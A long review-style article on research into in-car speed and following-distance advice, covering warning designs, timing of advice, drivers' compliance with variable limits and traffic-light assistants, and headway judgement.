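The vibrating pedal did the most to slow drivers and also frustrated them the most. It significantly lowered average speed on the 30 and 40 mph stretches. Beeps did so only at 30 mph, and the limiter with vibration did so at 20 and 30 mph. No design had a significant effect on the faster roads or over the whole route. Carsten and colleagues think the vibration worked because it was continuous, and that it annoyed drivers because they found it hard to hold the pedal where it would stop.

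We can learn little about habitual speeders from these speed results, because most of the participants kept to the limits anyway. Average speed can also miss short bursts of speeding. And since everyone drove without ISA first, some of the change in speed after that drive may come from getting used to the route. That problem doesn't affect the comparison among the five designs.

The resisting pedal had no significant effect on speed, possibly partly because of its settings. Its resistance dropped once the car was 6% over the limit, which is less than 32 mph in a 30 mph zone. Beyond that point, drivers felt only slightly more resistance than usual. A pedal that stayed stiff might have slowed drivers more, but they might also have liked it less.

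Drivers disliked the beeps and vibration, but they rated all five designs as somewhat useful, with no significant differences between them, so they were not rejecting ISA itself. When they imagined having a passenger, they found the beeps significantly more annoying and the limiter significantly more pleasant. Carsten and colleagues attribute this to privacy, because a passenger hears the beeps and knows that the driver is speeding, but can't detect the limiter. A voice saying "Slow down to 80" would be at least as public as a beep, although it need not imply that the driver has done anything wrong.

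ETSC, which commissioned the study, campaigned against allowing sound warnings in the EU rules, and the results supported its position. They also differ from survey answers. In *ISA in the USA*, over 60% of US drivers said they would accept a warning or leave it switched on, compared with about half for a resisting pedal or a limiter. A limiter sounds more intrusive than a beep to someone who has tried neither, but the beep may seem more intrusive after ten minutes of hearing it.

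Other experiments make it less clear that sound works better than a visual signal. In *Effect of In-Vehicle Audio Warning System on Driver's Speed Control Performance*, an older simulator study of roads leading into a town, only an audio warning in the car significantly reduced the chance of exceeding the limit by more than 20%. An illuminated speed sign made drivers slow down earlier, because they saw it before they heard the warning, but drivers who got the warning braked harder. Using both worked less well than the warning alone, perhaps because drivers who had already seen the sign ignored the sound.

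Orsini, De Cet and colleagues, in *Real-time coaching programs for Manage-How-You-Drive insurance schemes*, found no significant difference between sound and light, or between pleasant and unpleasant signals. Their system reacted to harsh braking and acceleration and did not mention speed. Some drivers got an unpleasant buzzer or a purple circle after a harsh manoeuvre, and others got a cheerful slot-machine sound or a white circle after a smooth one. Among the 74 drivers who completed all the trials, the share of time spent speeding fell from 16.1% to 10.1% when the feedback was on.

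Each group had only 14 to 21 drivers, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The study also had no comparison group without feedback, and between the two trials the researchers told all the drivers that their pay would depend on how they drove. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the money, which would fit Picco and colleagues' view of motivation.

### How insistent should a warning be?

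If drivers dislike the most insistent signals, one answer is to use them sparingly. Ekholm and Garp (2020) developed guidelines for this in *User acceptance of speed assistance systems*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology done with the car safety supplier Autoliv. They based the guidelines on earlier research and on interviews, a focus group and other qualitative studies with Swedish drivers.

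One recommendation is to start with a mild signal and give the driver a chance to respond before strengthening it. A stronger signal is meant to make drivers aware that they are speeding, so it will only irritate those who already know and have decided to carry on.

Tolerance is how far, and for how long, a driver can exceed the limit before the system reacts. Ekholm and Garp found that many drivers do not think of themselves as speeding until they are some way over the limit. They recommend more tolerance for stronger signals, so a symbol might change at once, but a sound would play only after the driver has been well over the limit for a while. In towns, where drivers worry more about hitting someone, the system could react sooner. In the American survey, only a quarter to a third of drivers would accept ISA reacting at 1 or 2 mph over the limit, while most would accept it at 10 mph.

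In the Leeds designs, beeps and vibration began after one second above the limit, however small the excess, so some of the annoyance may have been due to the strict threshold rather than the sound or vibration. But a system that stays silent until 10 mph over the limit gives no warning at 39 mph in a 30 mph zone, and drivers may come to treat the silence as permission.

The guidelines recommend feedback that clearly distinguishes right from wrong speeds, including a positive sign when the driver is within the limit. Drivers in Hasan and colleagues' study enjoyed the green band on the speedometer for much the same reason. The display should also make the correct action obvious, and stop alerting the driver as soon as they start to slow, or after a while if they ignore it. Ekholm and Garp would also suppress strong signals during overtaking.

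They advise letting drivers adjust the settings and choose their own speed. Drivers may welcome a system that holds them to a maximum they set themselves, even though they would resent the same restriction from the manufacturer.

Some of these recommendations conflict. The system should communicate the correct action, yet drivers do not want the car to tell them what to do. Showing the speed limit next to the current speed might satisfy both, but drivers in Picco and colleagues' study sped slightly more when they saw numbers. *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System* (US Department of Transportation, 2025) also recommends caution about numbers in visual warnings, based on drivers' comments in another simulator study. The Chalmers guidelines address what drivers will accept, and Ekholm and Garp did not measure whether a system that followed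 them would reduce speeding. Vibration that stopped when ignored would annoy drivers less, but the vibration tested in Leeds probably worked because it persisted.

### Speech, tone and explanations

Drivers can hear what to do and why without looking away from the road. *Evaluating longitudinal speed control dynamics approaching work zones* (Li, Wumai'er and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken prompts to slow down before roadworks, played from simulated roadside loudspeakers rather than inside the car. Forty-one drivers approached the roadworks once with ordinary signs, once with added road markings, and once with the markings plus four spoken prompts along the way.

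Drivers slowed by about the same amount with or without the prompts, because the barriers and mandatory limits left them little choice, but they braked more smoothly with the prompts. The early prompts, given while the road was still clear, lost some of their effect as drivers got used to them. Advice about traffic jams may lose effect in the same way, because it also has to come while the road looks clear.

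Very few researchers have tested how the tone or explanation of speed or distance advice affects drivers, and most of the recent work concerns other kinds of message. For example, *ProVoice* (2026), a paper on voice assistants in cars, cites a crowdsourcing study by Meck in which people found simple, polite suggestions easiest to understand while driving. In *Driving with voices* (2025), 84 people in a simulator heard spoken reminders in different styles and at different pitches. A very formal style, called "frozen", caused more stress and mental load when combined with an alto voice. In *A pilot study on the effectiveness of text and humanoid voice reminders*, drivers preferred a human-like voice to text, but the sample was small.

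Some developers already build a preference for politeness into their software. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) describes a way to score warnings written by a language model, partly on how acceptable drivers are likely to find them. A message starts at 0.5, loses 0.3 for each command and 0.2 for each forceful word such as "now" or "immediately", and gains 0.2 for each phrase such as "would you" or "consider". The result can't go below 0 or above 1. "Slow down now" would score 0, and "Would you consider slowing down?" would score 0.9. A second language model also rates how gentle the message is, and the final score combines this rating with the first score.

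Such a score is based on an assumption about drivers rather than their measured reactions. In Picco and colleagues' experiment, the blunt "slow down" was associated with the least speeding, but this rule would give it only 0.2. Polite wording also takes longer to say. If it adds two seconds, a car at 120 km/h travels another 67 metres before the driver has heard the whole message.

In their Chalmers master's thesis *There's no one in the whole haulage industry who says, damn*, written with Volvo, Forslund and Witte (2026) tested a language-model coach on the road that gave truck drivers fuel-saving advice, such as comments on hard braking. A researcher in the cab entered what the truck was doing, and the model turned it into a short spoken message that mentioned strengths as well as things to improve. The tablet showed only that advice was available, and drivers pressed a button to hear it,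 so that the messages wouldn't interrupt them.

The driver in the pilot test liked the mixture of praise and criticism, but said messages of that length would be impractical to read while driving. The driver also thought it unfair to criticise hard braking that heavy traffic had made unavoidable, and wanted to know where each event had happened, such as at a roundabout or a traffic light. Ekholm and Garp found little enthusiasm for a display that pointed out risks around the car, because drivers felt they could already see them. Drivers probably welcome an explanation more when it tells them something new or shows that the system has taken the circumstances into account.

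Six other drivers, all men working as test drivers or employees at Volvo, then tried an improved version for 30 to 90 minutes each. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it an average of 5 for ease of use and 4 for meeting their needs. The conversion formula that Forslund and Witte use turns these ratings into a usability score of about 61, somewhat below average. With only six drivers and no other version to compare, the ratings can't show whether the tone, the explanations or the button made any difference.

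## How early should advice come, and must drivers see the reason for it?

Advice meant to prevent a jam has to reach drivers while the road ahead still looks clear. If the system waits until drivers can see brake lights, they have a reason to slow down, but the traffic has already started to break down. Designers therefore need to know how much longer drivers hesitate when they see no reason for the advice, and whether anything other than visible braking can persuade them to slow down.

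### How much road does a driver need?

A driver at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second. If the driver takes 3 seconds to react to "Slow down to 80" and then slows gently, at 1.74 m/s², the car travels 83 metres before it starts to slow and another 80 metres while slowing ((27.8² − 22.2²) / (2 × 1.74)). It reaches 80 km/h about 163 metres after the message.

A driver who only lifts off the accelerator needs much more distance. If the car loses speed at 0.5 m/s², the slowing alone takes 278 metres. Each extra second before the driver lifts off adds 28 metres.

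### Slowing with and without visible braking

Yang measured this hesitation in 21 people with an average age of 28. Each drove 12 short scenarios on a straight two-lane motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. The simulator drove the car at first, then handed over control in the slower lane at about 100 km/h. The icon shown with the voice message looked like a speed limit sign, but participants knew they were free to ignore the advice.

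When the message came, the cars in the next lane had already slowed to 80 in four scenarios, were just starting to slow in another four, and were still going at full speed in the other four. The table shows the average time from the message until the driver braked. A negative time means the driver braked before the message.

| Cars in the next lane | Drivers who stayed in their lane | Drivers who changed lane |
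|---|---|---|
| Had already slowed | 3.24 s | −2.30 s |
| Were starting to slow | 2.94 s | 3.08 s |
| Had not yet slowed | 4.37 s | 3.66 s |

Drivers who stayed in their lane reacted 1.4 seconds later when the next lane had not yet slowed than when it was starting to slow. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 40 metres in that time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but Yang tested only for a delay, and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. The analysis also treated every drive as coming from a different person. The delay is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

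The message also came earliest in the scenarios without visible braking, so drivers may still have been settling in after taking control. That could explain part of the delay.

The figure of −2.30 seconds is weak evidence about the advice. When the next lane had already slowed, drivers who changed lane did so an average of 6.5 seconds before the message. Yang thinks they braked early because they had seen the other cars slowing. They had also just moved in among cars doing 80, so they had to brake anyway.

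When the next lane was still moving fast, some of the drivers who changed lane briefly sped up after hearing the message, though Yang does not report how many. A driver moving from a lane at 100 km/h into one at 120 km/h has to speed up to fit in, so speeding up need not mean the driver was defying the advice.

The lane changes may matter more. Drivers changed lane in about half of all drives. Yang writes in the conclusion that there were more lane changes when no braking was visible, but the rates were 47% in those scenarios and 50% in the others. The timing did differ. With no braking in view, drivers changed lane almost 5 seconds after the message on average, so many of them heard "Slow down to 80" and then moved into the faster lane. Yang ended each drive 5 seconds after a lane change, so we don't know what those drivers would have done next.

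### Did the drivers comply?

Drivers settled at 80.04 km/h on average, almost exactly the advised speed. This shows that they could carry out the advice, but it is weak evidence that they wanted to. Every other car in the simulation followed the advice, so a driver who stayed in lane soon had a car ahead doing 80. Yang also counted a final speed only if it had been steady for the last 3 seconds. There were no drives without a message, so the effect of the voice is hard to separate from the effect of the slowing traffic.

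Drivers slowed at 1.74 m/s² instead of the planned 2.00, and some said the planned rate felt slightly too aggressive. Yang warns that gentle braking could bring cars to the advised speed too late, but from 100 km/h it adds only about 10 metres. Slow reactions add another 52 metres, because Yang had allowed 2.5 seconds for drivers to react, and those who stayed in their lane and saw no braking took 4.37. The message would have to come about 62 metres, or a little over 2 seconds, earlier to make up for both.

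These results come from a simplified, fixed version of COBRA. The full algorithm can recalculate its plan for a car if the driver slows too early, slows too much or changes lane. Yang's version calculated where to play the message only once, at the start of each scenario. No jam could form in the simulation, so drivers also could not see what happens when people ignore the advice.

After the last drive, participants rated the system on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the message clear (4.57) and were willing to use such a system in daily driving (4.50). They were less sure that the advice matched the situation on the road (3.65).

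Perceived safety averaged only 2.68, which Yang's summary links to the scenarios without visible braking. But participants gave one rating for all 12 drives, so the ratings can't show which scenarios felt less safe. The score also may not be bad, because the items seem to have been about worries, such as a collision from behind (2.41) or from the side while changing lanes (3.05). If a high number means more worry, drivers were not very worried on average.

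In written comments, several participants asked for earlier messages, especially when they could see no reason to slow. One wrote, "If the message came earlier, I would feel more confident about slowing down." An earlier message would give drivers time to hesitate and still slow gently, but it would also leave them waiting longer before they could see any braking. Yang did not vary these two intervals separately, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time would outweigh the extra doubt.

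### Announcing a speed limit before the sign

On many motorways, electronic signs above the lanes show variable speed limits, which change with the traffic. Payre and Diels (2022), in *Driving Behaviour and Usability*, tested a phone app that showed drivers the next limit before they reached the sign. The phone, mounted on the centre console, played a short tone and displayed the limit for 4 seconds, either 250 or 500 metres before the sign. At 70 mph (113 km/h), that is 8 or 16 seconds ahead.

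Twenty students and staff at Coventry University first drove a simulated motorway without the app. Ten then drove with the 250-metre warning and the other ten with the 500-metre warning. The speed limit varied between 50 and 70 mph in steps of 10, with no queue or roadworks to explain the changes. The table shows drivers' average speeds in km/h as they passed under the signs that lowered the limit.

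| New limit | 250 m group, without app | 250 m group, with app | 500 m group, without app | 500 m group, with app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | 113.4 | 103.3 | 114.8 | 96.7 |
| 50 mph (80 km/h) | 96.4 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 82.3 |

Without the app, drivers passed under each sign at roughly the old limit. With 500 metres of warning, they passed at or close to the new limit, and with 250 metres, at a speed about halfway between the two.

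Nobody used the brakes, which probably explains the difference. If a car slows at 0.5 m/s² when the driver lifts off the accelerator, going from 70 to 60 mph takes 260 metres, plus 94 metres for a reaction time of 3 seconds. The total of 354 metres fits within 500 metres but not 250.

Early notice led drivers to speed up too soon when the limit was about to rise. In the last 250 metres before the sign that raised it from 50 to 60 mph (80 to 97 km/h), the 500-metre group averaged 91 km/h, compared with 83 km/h when the same drivers drove without the app. An app could avoid this by announcing lower limits early and higher ones only at the sign.

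Payre and Diels also found that speeds varied more with the app, which they see as a possible safety problem. Before the 60 mph sign, for instance, the standard deviation of speed rose from about 1.7 km/h to as much as 4.1 km/h. But these figures don't show that anyone drove erratically, because a driver who slows before the sign will show more variation than one who stays at 70 mph. Even a perfectly smooth drop of 16 km/h along the measured stretch would give a standard deviation of about 4.6 km/h.

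Drivers liked the app. They gave it a usability score of 81.5, well above the average for products in general, and rated it 1.18 for usefulness and 0.49 for satisfaction on the Van der Laan scale. On average they would have paid £3.05 for it, but they did not want it to replace the overhead signs. They rated it as not very distracting. However, Payre and Diels did not measure workload, which they note could increase when drivers are shown the same information twice.

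So drivers will slow down without seeing a reason in the traffic, at least under these conditions. The researchers had told them to follow the overhead limits, the phone showed a legal limit, and a sign confirmed it within seconds. If COBRA's advice prevents a jam, drivers who follow it get no such confirmation.

### Three signs before a real queue

Drivers on real roads are less obedient. In *Driver speed compliance following automatic incident detection*, Varotto, Jansen and colleagues (2021) studied drivers who used specially equipped cars for everyday trips in the Netherlands. Sensors in the surface of Dutch motorways detect queues, and a system with fixed rules sets the speed limits shown on signs. When the average speed at a sensor drops below 35 km/h, the sign there shows a limit of 50 km/h. The two signs before it show 70 and then 50, both with flashing lights, so that approaching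 drivers slow down in stages.

Between them, 27 drivers passed all three signs 201 times. The researchers counted a driver as complying if, 200 metres past the sign, the car was less than 6 km/h above the limit. Drivers complied with the first sign 34% of the time, the second 60% and the third 72%.

Drivers were already averaging about 43 km/h some 250 metres before the third sign, so traffic was probably holding most of them below the limit. Their compliance there therefore doesn't show that drivers choose to comply once they can see the queue.

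The first sign is the better test because drivers could still choose their speed there. Those who did not comply were driving at 96 km/h on average about 250 metres before the sign. Slowing to 76 km/h, just within the tolerance, takes about 134 metres at 1 m/s², and they had about 450 metres before the researchers measured their speed again. They had enough room to slow down, so something else must have caused the low compliance, such as not noticing the sign or seeing no need to obey it yet.

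Varotto and colleagues used a statistical model to find out which conditions raised compliance:

- Drivers complied more with the two flashing signs if they were already going slowly or slowing down. For the first sign, the model's coefficients give a chance of about 54% for a driver approaching at 80 km/h, 30% at 90 and 14% at 100, with everything else at its average.
- They complied more with all three signs when the next sign was closer. A gap 100 metres shorter than average raises the chance at the first sign from 30% to about 36%.
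- They complied more with the second sign on roads with fewer lanes.
- They may also have complied more with the first sign when they were closing in on a slower car or had kept their eyes on the road, but the evidence for both is weak (p = 0.09).

To explain the effect of closely spaced signs, Varotto and colleagues suggest that drivers may see several at once, which would give them confirmation before they have to act. They did not test this explanation, and roads with closely spaced signs may differ in other ways. They also cite a simulator study by Conran and Abbas, in which drivers complied more when message signs had told them about the lower limit in advance and when the change was small.

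### How far can a limit run ahead of the traffic?

Better prediction would let a system warn drivers sooner. Since March 2024, a policy trained by machine learning has set the speed limits on overhead signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the earlier system, which used no machine learning. The new policy was 14% more accurate at warning drivers of slower traffic ahead, and it cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75%.

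In the simulated traffic used for training, Zhang and colleagues assumed that only 5% of drivers would comply by choice. They expected the effective compliance rate to be much higher, because a driver who keeps to the limit slows the drivers behind.

The road's operators also restrict what the policy can display. The limit may drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, and it should not differ much from the current speed of traffic. The second rule probably makes the signs more believable, because drivers rarely see a low limit above fast traffic. But it would rule out a message like COBRA's "Slow down to 80" while cars in the next lane are still going 120.

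## How do other road users affect whether drivers follow advice?

A driver who slows for no visible reason also holds up the people behind, who have not heard the advice. Some drivers on Hasan and colleagues' ring road felt they were causing the jam, although software drove all the other cars. Rittger (2015), in *Driving Behaviour and Driver Assistance at Traffic Light Intersections*, studied drivers who had real people driving behind them.

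### Four drivers in a row

Forty people drove in groups of four through a simulated town with a speed limit of 50 km/h. They sat at separate driving stations, divided by curtains, but shared the same virtual road. Two drivers in each group had an assistant that told them to drive, coast or brake, with a target of 0, 20 or 30 km/h. The assistant used fixed rules to calculate its advice from the timing of the next traffic light and the car's speed and distance from it. The other two drivers did not know the assistant existed.

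Each group passed 16 traffic lights, and the drivers changed order after each one. At half of the lights, drivers who followed the advice would arrive on green without stopping. The other lights stayed red, and the assistant recommended a gentle stop. The advice began either 200 or 400 metres before the light. Following early advice can feel very slow, because a car takes 72 seconds to cover 400 metres at a steady 20 km/h and 29 seconds at the speed limit.

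Drivers with the assistant pulled a lever whenever they felt they were bothering someone, while those without it pulled a lever when another driver angered them. Both groups pulled more often when the advice began at 400 metres. Drivers with the assistant felt they bothered others least at the back of the line, where nobody was following them. Relative to how long each type of advice was displayed, they pulled the lever most often when advised to coast down to 20 km/h.

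Drivers with the assistant worried more than they needed to about bothering others. Rittger's counts for the first three places in the line include 109 approaches in which a driver with the assistant felt bothersome. In 48 of these (44%), the driver directly behind also signalled anger by pulling a lever (the thesis gives the overall figure as 40.4%). In the rest, the driver behind either didn't mind or wasn't annoyed enough to signal it. Even the anger that was signalled may have been about a car further ahead.

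Drivers with the assistant got through more lights without stopping than drivers without it. But drivers stopped unnecessarily more often when they were towards the front of the line and when the advice began at 400 metres. In these same situations, they most often felt they were bothering others. Rittger concludes that drivers are less likely to follow the advice when they expect to annoy the people behind them.

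That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Drivers without the assistant also stopped less often towards the back, and the average difference between front and back was about as large for them. They had no advice to ignore, so part of the pattern must have another cause, such as slower cars ahead delaying their arrival until the light was green.

The instructions provide a better test of whether feeling bothersome makes drivers less compliant. Rittger told half of the drivers with the assistant that they must follow it, and the other half that they could follow it whenever they wanted. In the first three places, drivers with a choice felt bothersome in 73 approaches and drivers without a choice in only 36, perhaps because those who had to follow the system could blame it. The two groups did not differ significantly overall in how often they stopped, so feeling much more bothersome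 apparently did not make drivers much less compliant.

In an extra test, the same 40 people approached a green light at the lowest speed they would accept as a recommendation. The median choice was about 30 km/h. A car behind them made no significant difference, though it may not have put much pressure on them because it was simulated. Rittger then raised the assistant's lowest recommended speed from 20 to 30 km/h, except when advising a stop.

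Other drivers can also make it impossible to follow the advice. Rittger describes an earlier experiment by Mühlbacher, also with groups of four, in which an assistant recommended 50 km/h while the car in front slowed below 30 km/h. This time, the driver with the assistant got angry. Drivers reported the most anger when two of the four had the assistant, and the least when none did. A new system would operate in this kind of mixed traffic for years.

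### What a better display can do

In another experiment, Rittger tested whether drivers would follow the advice more closely with a better display. Thirty-two people each tried eight versions, made by switching three kinds of information on or off: a target speed, an action such as "coast", and traffic light information (how soon the light would change and what colour it would be when the car arrived).

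Drivers stayed closest to the recommended speed when the display gave both a target speed and an action. The target speed helped most when the light was about to turn green and drivers had to hold a steady speed to arrive on green. The action helped more when they had to stop, probably because "0 km/h" is puzzling 200 metres before a light, whereas drivers can follow "coast" at once. Among the displays that gave any of the three kinds of information, drivers also took the shortest glances at the one with only a speed and an action, averaging about 0.75 seconds.

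Drivers liked the version with all three best. Rittger thinks they valued the information about the light as an explanation, since advice to keep driving at 50 km/h towards a red light seems wrong unless the driver knows it will soon turn green.

The researchers told everyone to follow the advice as closely as possible, and there were no other cars in the driver's lane. The experiment therefore shows which display makes advice easiest to follow, but it didn't test whether drivers would follow it with someone behind them. With the lane empty, a few drivers went even slower than the assistant recommended. They had noticed that the predicted colour changed from red to green if they slowed enough, so they dropped below 20 km/h to avoid stopping.

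### The same drivers on a real road

On real roads, drivers using speed advice may have other drivers behind them. In *Comparison of Real and Simulated Driving for a Static Driving Simulator*, Krause, Yilmaz and Bengler had 20 drivers use a traffic-light assistant both on a road near Munich and in a simulator. The assistant came from the KOLIBRI project, which ran from 2011 to 2013. A smartphone beside the steering wheel showed which speeds, within the limit, would get the car to the next light on green. If none would, it showed that the driver should prepare to stop. It also showed an alert when the car was more than 10 km/h over the limit.

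The route was 6.5 km long, with seven sets of traffic lights and two lanes in each direction. The speed limit was mostly 100 km/h, falling to 70 km/h near the lights. For the comparison in the table, engineers had timed the lights as a green wave, so a car travelling at a suitable speed could pass successive lights without stopping.

| | Simulator, no assistant | Simulator, assistant | Road, no assistant | Road, assistant |
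|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven more than 5 km/h over the limit | 40.0% | 22.7% | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| Fuel per 100 km | 7.5 l | 7.0 l | 5.9 l | 6.0 l |

The assistant reduced speeding by 43% in the simulator and 30% on the road. The reduction on the road was statistically significant, though Krause and colleagues tested only for a decrease (p = 0.02; a two-sided test would give about 0.04). Drivers who sped more with the assistant in the simulator also tended to speed more with it on the road (a correlation of 0.81). In an earlier simulator experiment, a version without the speed alert reduced speeding by a similar amount, so the recommendations probably caused most of the reduction.

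In the simulator, the assistant saved fuel beyond what the green wave had saved, but on the road it saved no additional fuel. A fault in the simulator's brakes slowed the car slightly whenever the driver coasted, which makes the fuel figures harder to compare.

Social pressure is only one possible reason why the advice had a weaker effect on the road than in the simulator. In the simulator, the cars ahead and behind stayed at a fixed distance and never reacted to the driver, whereas a real driver behind could get impatient. But drivers on the road also sped only about half as much to begin with, which left less to improve. The road was quiet, with fewer than 500 vehicles an hour in each direction, and anyone in a hurry could overtake. Krause and colleagues did not measure what drivers felt about the cars behind them, or how closely they matched the recommended speeds, which is part of following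 such advice along with staying within the limit.

The participants were also an unusual group. Nineteen of the 20 were men, all were between 25 and 35, and eight already knew the assistant. On the road, their average workload score rose from about 14 to 26 out of 100 when they used the assistant. Krause and colleagues think the score rose mainly because the drive was boring without it, and report that another experiment found no measurable extra mental load.

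### Advice for the good of the traffic

Drivers who follow traffic-light advice avoid a stop, but they may gain nothing from following advice to prevent motorway jams. Connected Cruise Control (CCC), a Dutch project, was meant to give drivers on busy motorways this kind of advice about speed, distance and lane. Martens, Risto and Wilschut write in *Connected Cruise Control* that it would use traffic predictions, road sensors, position data from other cars and an in-car camera. The project's experiments on following distance also tested whether drivers could carry out the advice.

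In *Factors influencing compliance to tactical driver advice*, Risto and Martens (2013) tested the system on a real road to find out whether people would want to follow its advice. They asked drivers to say what they were thinking as the advice came in, then searched the transcripts for factors that could affect compliance. This method catches first reactions that drivers may have forgotten by the time they fill in a questionnaire. But the reasons drivers give aloud may not be the ones that determined their decisions, and Risto and Martens treat the factors as a source of hypotheses for later experiments.

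Risto's doctoral thesis combined this work with a survey and several simulator experiments. According to *Cooperative In-Vehicle Advice* (2014), a summary by the Dutch transport research school TRAIL, drivers were generally able to follow the advice, but several factors could make them less willing to do so. They valued accurate information about the traffic ahead, which could make them more likely to accept and comply with the system.

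In a separate survey of Dutch drivers, one of the strongest reasons people gave for using such a system was seeing that it improved traffic. They also wanted it to be mandatory, so that everyone would have it. But it is easier to require a device in every car by law than to make drivers follow voluntary recommendations.

### Who pays and who benefits?

Risto and Martens (2013), in *Assessing driver's ability to estimate compliance rates to in-car, advisory driver support*, describe the choice to follow advice as a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each person does better by leaving it to the others. One of their examples is a driver who obeys advice to leave a crowded middle lane and ends up worse off, between lorries in the slow lane, while the other drivers benefit. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1971 that no driver "suffers the losses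 that he imposes on the people behind him". Drivers also don't receive the benefits they create for others.

In an invented example, 100 drivers in a line are each advised to drive at 80 km/h instead of 120 for one kilometre. Following the advice adds 15 seconds to a driver's trip (45 seconds instead of 30). Each driver who complies also saves everyone further back half a second by keeping the traffic smooth. If *k* drivers ahead comply, a driver saves 0.5*k* seconds by ignoring the advice and 0.5*k* − 15 by following it. Ignoring it is therefore 15 seconds faster for that driver, whatever the others do.

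Yet if all 100 comply, they save almost 10 seconds on average. The first 30 drivers lose time, the 31st neither loses nor saves any, and the other 69 save time. Someone who drives the road every day, sometimes near the front and sometimes near the back, would save time over many trips if everyone complied. But on any given day, that driver would still arrive sooner by ignoring the advice.

The dilemma can be milder in real traffic. If a jam has already formed, a driver who slows down early may lose little or no time, because they would otherwise have to wait in the queue. On a single lane, one driver who slows also makes everyone behind slow, whether or not they want to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues were counting on this effect near Nashville.

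So the benefit doesn't always depend on having many volunteers. But it may take more of them on a motorway with several lanes, where people can overtake. CCC's lane advice also works only if enough drivers change lanes at the right time.

### Can drivers tell how many others comply?

Many people cooperate only if others do too, which economists call conditional cooperation. If drivers behave this way, whether they follow the advice depends on how many others they believe are following it. Risto and Martens tested whether drivers could judge from the traffic around them how many others were complying.

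Forty-two experienced drivers, with an average age of almost 54, drove nine short stretches of simulated motorway. The stretches covered a lane that ended, an entry ramp and a straight road with a crowded left lane. In each of these three situations, the researchers set the share of cars following CCC's advice to 10%, 50% and 90%. Those cars changed lanes as advised or left more room for others to merge. Half of the participants knew only the general purpose of the system. The other half also learned what advice it would give in each situation and saw diagrams of how complying cars would move.

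After each stretch, participants estimated what percentage of drivers were complying. The table gives their average estimates. The averages for 90% compliance are approximate, calculated from the average errors by assuming that hardly anyone guessed above 90%.

| Cars actually complying | Estimate with general information | Estimate with detailed information |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% |
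| 90% | about 37% | about 26% |

Participants' estimates did not change significantly with the true rate in either group, and the average error was about 40 percentage points in both. Answering "50%" every time would have given an average error of only 27 points. Participants rated their confidence between 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which Risto and Martens consider rather high for such poor estimates.

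People given detailed information were more pessimistic about how many drivers were complying, but no more accurate. They may have been looking for particular manoeuvres and seen few that stood out from ordinary driving. Traffic mostly kept flowing at all three compliance rates, with brief disturbances and no jams, and the less informed group may have taken this as a sign that many drivers were complying.

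When few drivers comply, uninformed people think that many do. Risto and Martens see this as an advantage because it could keep those people cooperating until the system becomes widely used. They therefore advise against giving drivers additional information about how such a system works.

The evidence doesn't fully support this recommendation. When 90% of drivers were following the system, both groups believed that most were ignoring it, so the same misjudgement could discourage people just when cooperation was working. Keeping drivers uninformed may also reduce their trust, since people may want to know the reasons for the advice, as one of Hasan and colleagues' drivers did.

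### Does low compliance put drivers off?

Drivers in the estimation experiment couldn't tell 10% compliance from 90%. At least for the kinds of advice the experiment covered, drivers therefore probably wouldn't notice others ignoring the advice and stop following it themselves.

The evidence for the second step comes mainly from people's answers in the Dutch survey and from studies of cooperation outside traffic. Risto and Martens asked their 42 participants for estimates but did not test whether those with low estimates were less willing to follow advice. Drivers could also assume that others won't cooperate without looking at the traffic.

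Researchers could test the effect of other drivers' compliance directly by giving drivers the same advice in the same traffic, telling some that most people follow it and others that few do, and comparing their speeds. Designers have already tried putting such information in the car. *The Persuasive Automobile* describes a simulator study of lane advice at Delft University of Technology that used two ways of persuading drivers. In one, drivers earned points and competed with each other. In the second, the display used live information on how many drivers were complying.

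A live count of how many drivers are following the advice would replace guesses with the true figure, but it could discourage drivers from cooperating with a new system. Drivers with only general information guessed that 44% were complying when the true figure was 10%, so an accurate count would show them far less cooperation than they had imagined. On a road where 90% were complying, the same count would be encouraging.

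## Can drivers follow advice about the distance to the car ahead?

Drivers can check their speed on the speedometer, but few cars show the gap to the car ahead. A driver told to keep a 2-second gap therefore has to judge it by eye, and may get it wrong even when willing to follow the advice. This was a problem for Connected Cruise Control, the Dutch advisory system for busy motorways, which Risto and Martens describe as sometimes advising drivers to lengthen their gap so that others could merge.

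### Seconds or metres?

Risto and Martens (2011), in *Assessing drivers ability to carry out headway advice in motorway car driving*, asked 20 people to follow advice about the distance to the car ahead in nine simulator tasks. Half heard the advice in seconds and half in metres. The error was the absolute difference between the advised gap and the one the driver chose. Errors grew with speed but did not differ between the two groups or with the size of the advised gap. Drivers varied widely, so a comparison of two groups of ten could easily miss a real difference.

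A difference between seconds and metres did appear when the same people tried both. In a master's thesis, *Headway Performance in the University of Twente Driving Simulator*, Stam (2013) had 22 university employees follow a car at 80, 100 and 120 km/h, once in the simulator and once on a German motorway. Stam asked them to keep a gap of 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds, or the same gap in metres (for example, 56 metres for 2 seconds at 100 km/h), and they said when they thought they had reached it. The table shows the average gaps they chose, converted to seconds.

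| Advised gap | Chosen gap, advice in seconds | Chosen gap, advice in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.86 s | 1.41 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.13 s | 1.99 s |
| 2 s | 1.52 s | 2.40 s |

On average, the gaps were 20% too short when the advice was in seconds and 31% too long when it was in metres. Risto and Martens measured the size of drivers' errors but not their direction, which may be why they found no difference between the units. Stam compared average gaps and found no significant effect of speed, possibly because some drivers left too much room at high speed and others too little, which would hardly change the average.

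One driver badly misjudged both short and long gaps. When told to keep a 1-second gap at 120 km/h on the motorway, the driver came within 3.6 metres of the car ahead. When told to keep 67 metres, the driver dropped back to about 400. A week later, the driver had realised that the first gap must have been far too short, but made both mistakes again in the simulator, with gaps of 5.3 and 433 metres.

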